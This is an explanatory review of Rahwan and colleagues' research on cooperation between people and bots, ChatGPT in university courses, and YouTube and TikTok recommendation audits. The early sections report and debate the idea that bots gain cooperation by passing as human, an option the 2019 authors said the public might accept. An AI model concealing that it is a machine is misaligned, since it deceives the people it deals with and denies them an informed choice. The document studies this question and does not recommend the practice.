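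When Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that made phone bookings and sounded human, critics demanded that such systems identify themselves as machines. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, measured how much this disclosure might reduce the efficiency of cooperation between people and machines. Both Rahwan brothers were co-authors.

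The team recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. About half the participants played with another person. The rest played with a bot that ran S++, an algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The team told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the others, to separate the effect of how the bot played from the effect of people thinking it was a bot.

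Counting both correctly and incorrectly labeled partners, participants cooperated in 46% of decisions with bots and 41% with humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even when the partner had cooperated from the start. A bot that passed as human therefore did better than a real person, while a bot that disclosed that it was a bot lost this advantage. The disclosed bot did as well as humans only late in the game, because cooperation between humans had declined by then.

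The bot's learning may have added to the problem. S++ adjusts its expected payoff as it plays, and tries for mutual cooperation less often as that payoff falls. It fell furthest with players who knew they were facing a bot. The researchers also told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but the advice made little difference to how they played.

Rahwan and his co-authors argued that the public would have to decide in advance whether bots may pass as human, because a bot can't ask for permission without revealing that it is a bot. They did not conclude that bots should do so. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, preferred a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm, according to Nature Middle East (2019). The experiment cannot settle that disagreement, because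 it measured the effect of disclosure in one simple game, and people may react differently in a phone call or at a help desk.

Makovi and Rahwan then studied people who knew, or thought they knew, that they were dealing with machines. For Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, the question was whether people treat bots by the same social rules as humans. The authors ran five studies with 7,917 participants, using a game with four roles:

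- A Helper decides whether to split some money equally with a Beneficiary, who has none.
- A Punisher watches, and can give up a quarter of their own money to make a Helper who refuses lose half.
- A Trustor learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples, and the player who receives it chooses how much to return.

In the main study, the authors compared human Beneficiaries with bots. The Helpers and Punishers in this comparison were all human.

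| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a refusal to share | 48% | 27% |
| Trust a Helper gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Trust a Punisher gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

The trust gain is the percentage of their money that Trustors sent to players who shared or punished, minus the percentage they sent to players who did not. Sharing with a bot earned almost as much trust as sharing with a person. The trust gain from sharing with a bot was smaller mainly because Trustors were more forgiving of people who refused to share with one. Rahwan and his co-authors suggested that people are less generous to bots partly because they have less to gain from it and less to fear if they refuse. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, since the researchers did not vary the rewards for generosity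 separately.

Although a bot has no use for money, 59% of people shared some with one. In a preliminary study, participants said that bots do not want money but behave as if they do. Rahwan and his co-authors think people share with bots largely to show other humans that they are trustworthy.

Participants also underestimated how many others thought Helpers should share, so the researchers told some Trustors that most people thought so and tested whether this changed their decisions. In one study the message raised the trust that bots earned by sharing with people from 44 to 55 points, but had no clear effect on the trust people earned by sharing with bots. In another study it raised the trust in people who shared with bots from 37 to 46 points, but had no clear effect for bots. These inconsistent results are weak evidence that the message increases trust. The researchers also analysed only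 the Trustors who believed the message, and in the second study they compared them with a group that had received no message. People who believe an experimenter may be more trusting to begin with.

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested incentives instead in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, players chose how many of their tokens to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token contributed therefore returned 0.4 to the player and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The experimenters told some players that their three partners were machines. All the players were human, so bots' behaviour could not explain any difference in the results.

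Players who thought their partners were machines contributed less. Rahwan and his co-authors call this gap the machine penalty, and estimated it at between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens a round in the basic game. It persisted when players could pay to reward one another, and when they could pay to punish one another. When they could do both, the estimate ranged from −1.5 to 2.3 tokens, which was not credible evidence of a gap.

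They had not predicted this result, and their explanation is exploratory. With rewards alone, players who thought they were facing machines often cut their contributions after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could get away with contributing. These players stopped doing this once punishment was possible, although players in every version of the game punished others in only about 2% to 4% of cases.

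The gap narrowed partly because people gave less to partners they knew were human. Compared with having one tool, having both raised contributions in groups with supposed machines by 1.8 tokens, while contributions among players who knew their partners were human fell by about 1 token. The fall was not statistically significant, but it accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing. A designer who wants the most cooperation overall might therefore do better with rewards or punishments alone if most participants are human.

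Language models may offer another solution, because they can talk to their partners as well as choose moves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether that partner was a human or a machine. They cooperated about as much with agents designed to act fairly as with humans. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that almost always cooperated. The disadvantage of the "bot" label in 2019 may therefore have depended partly on what a bot could do to gain people's cooperation.

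### ChatGPT in university courses

In *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2023), Rahwan, Zaki and dozens of colleagues compared an early version of ChatGPT with students at their university. Faculty members supplied ten questions from each course and three student answers to each question. ChatGPT also answered each question three times. The researchers then shuffled all the answers together, and three graders per course marked them.

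ChatGPT matched or beat the students in nine of the 32 courses, including data structures, public policy and biopsychology. It fell furthest behind on questions involving mathematics, followed by trick questions. Two programs for detecting AI-written text often mistook human answers for ChatGPT's and vice versa. When ChatGPT's answers were disguised, the programs missed 95% of them.

These grades are out of date because later models are far more capable than the one tested. Mathematics, that model's weakest subject, has become one of AI's great strengths. In the accompanying surveys, 57% of students at NYU Abu Dhabi planned to use ChatGPT for assignments, while 69% of professors there planned to treat its use as plagiarism.

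### The YouTube audit

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers use automated accounts that pose as users and record what a platform shows them. Rahwan and Zaki's team used this method in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023). They created 360 accounts and gave each a political identity, from far left to far right, by having it watch 30 videos with that leaning. Each account then watched 30 videos from an assigned political category, a different one for most accounts, and finally followed YouTube's top recommendation 30 times. The accounts received 120,880 distinct recommendations between December 2022 and January 2023.

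YouTube's recommendations drew accounts away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right than from the far left. Only 3% of recommendations to new accounts concerned news and politics. Of those, 42% were left-leaning and 6% right-leaning, with most of the rest in the centre. Left-leaning videos were more common in the dataset, but the skew remained after Rahwan and his co-authors allowed for this.

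### The TikTok audit

The team then studied TikTok. Zaki told PsyPost that they wanted to repeat the YouTube study on a platform popular with young people. They were also interested because US politicians feared that TikTok's Chinese owners could use its algorithm to promote a political agenda. Ibrahim and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in May 2026.

Each week from 30 April 2024 until the US election in November, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on separate phones. They used location-masking software to make the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia, representing a Democratic, a Republican and a swing state. They trained most accounts for a day by playing up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. Three accounts a week, all set to Georgia, received no training and served as a neutral comparison. For the next six days, the researchers played up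 to ten seconds of each video TikTok recommended to each account.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that 323 of 567 runs over 27 weeks were usable. TikTok suspended some accounts, and the phones assigned to Texas lost their internet connection for part of the summer while nobody was available to fix it. Rahwan and his coauthors had planned to exclude any run with fewer than 500 recommendations, but they lowered the minimum to 150 because the accounts watched fewer videos than expected.

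The accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations, covering 176,252 different videos. The researchers could analyse the 40,264 that had English transcripts. They used three language models to classify whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked, and political science students checked a sample of 500. A video counted as co-partisan if it praised the party an account was trained to prefer or attacked the opposing party, and as cross-partisan if it favoured the opposing party in either of these ways.

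Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content than Democratic-trained accounts, which received about 7.5% more cross-partisan content. These figures are probably percentage points, because Democratic-trained accounts saw about twice as much cross-partisan content overall. Nearly all of that difference came from attacks on the account's own party. Democratic-trained accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican-trained accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%. The rates for videos praising the other party were low and almost equal, at 2.9% and 2.3%. The attacks clustered in a few subjects, mainly immigration, crime and foreign policy.

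Popularity alone did not explain the skew. If Republican videos attracted more likes and comments, an algorithm that promotes popular videos would recommend them more often to everyone. To test this, the researchers built 48 models that chose videos only by visible measures such as likes, comments, plays and follower numbers. All of them predicted a much smaller Republican skew than the real one. Democratic videos did better on most of these measures. Even on the combination of measures that most favoured Republican videos, their lead would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the result.

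These tests make it unlikely that visible popularity explains the pattern, but TikTok has data that the researchers could not see. For example, it does not publish how long people watch each video, and a recommendation system could rely heavily on that. Zaki went too far when he told Dolan that differences in engagement could not explain the pattern, because the researchers could rule out only the forms of engagement they observed.

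The training videos are another possible cause. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while most of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. TikTok might treat someone who watches politicians' official channels as interested in politics generally, and show that person more videos from both sides. The Republican training videos also contained somewhat more attacks on the other party, though the difference was not statistically significant. The share of attacks in an account's training videos did not predict how many it saw later, which is evidence against attacks as the cause. The difference between officeholders and independent creators remains a possible explanation.

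The accounts also differed from those of most real users, because all were a week old or less, listed ages between 22 and 24, and were used for little except watching videos. Rahwan and his colleagues chose TikTok because people have less control over its feed than over YouTube's, but users can still press a "Not Interested" button. Researchers at Northeastern University (2026) found that the button generally worked better than swiping past a video, although some topics came back quickly once their test accounts stopped using it. A Democrat annoyed by anti-Democratic videos could therefore probably see fewer of them, at least for a while. The audit tested new, mostly passive accounts, so the skew for long-standing users could be smaller or larger.

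Rahwan and his co-authors also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users to find out whether they had noticed a skew. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content that favoured their own party, and described the political content in their feeds as more positive and more favourable to Trump. These answers are consistent with the audit but support it only weakly. The sample was not representative, and 55% of it was Republican. The questions also covered the 12 months from March 2024, which included Trump's victory and the start of his presidency, so Republicans had reason to find politics more cheerful regardless of TikTok's algorithm.

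The researchers could not tell whether TikTok's skew towards Republicans came from the company's rules, the supply of videos or some combination of the two, and Zaki told Dolan that they had documented "a pattern in outcomes, not intent". The skew appeared in all three states. Rahwan and Zaki's team had earlier found a skew in the opposite direction on YouTube, which makes it harder to attribute the TikTok result to the researchers' own politics.

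### Rahwan's public statements

Rahwan spoke more firmly about the TikTok study's reliability than about its consequences. He told Dolan that the consistency of the gaps mattered on a platform that serves political content to tens of millions of young voters daily. He also said the results had survived "48 robustness checks". That number refers to the models of visible engagement, which are variations on one test, though the team also ran several other kinds of check. He cautioned that "we can't say this changed anyone's vote".

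In the joint post about the audit, he and his co-authors went further, arguing that platforms with so much sway over what voters learn about politics "deserve far more transparency and scrutiny". They did not propose a particular law or remedy. The *Nature* paper contrasts the European Union, where large platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections, with the United States, where the Constitution gives them much more freedom to choose what they show. It calls for better ways to govern such platforms without favoring either approach.

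His published statements on whether machines should identify themselves, also written with co-authors, have changed in emphasis. In 2019 he and his co-authors treated hiding that a machine is a machine as an option the public might reasonably accept in return for better cooperation. By 2025 he, Makovi and their colleagues described it as effective but at odds with the transparency requirements in many new codes of AI ethics, and looked for ways to improve cooperation without it.
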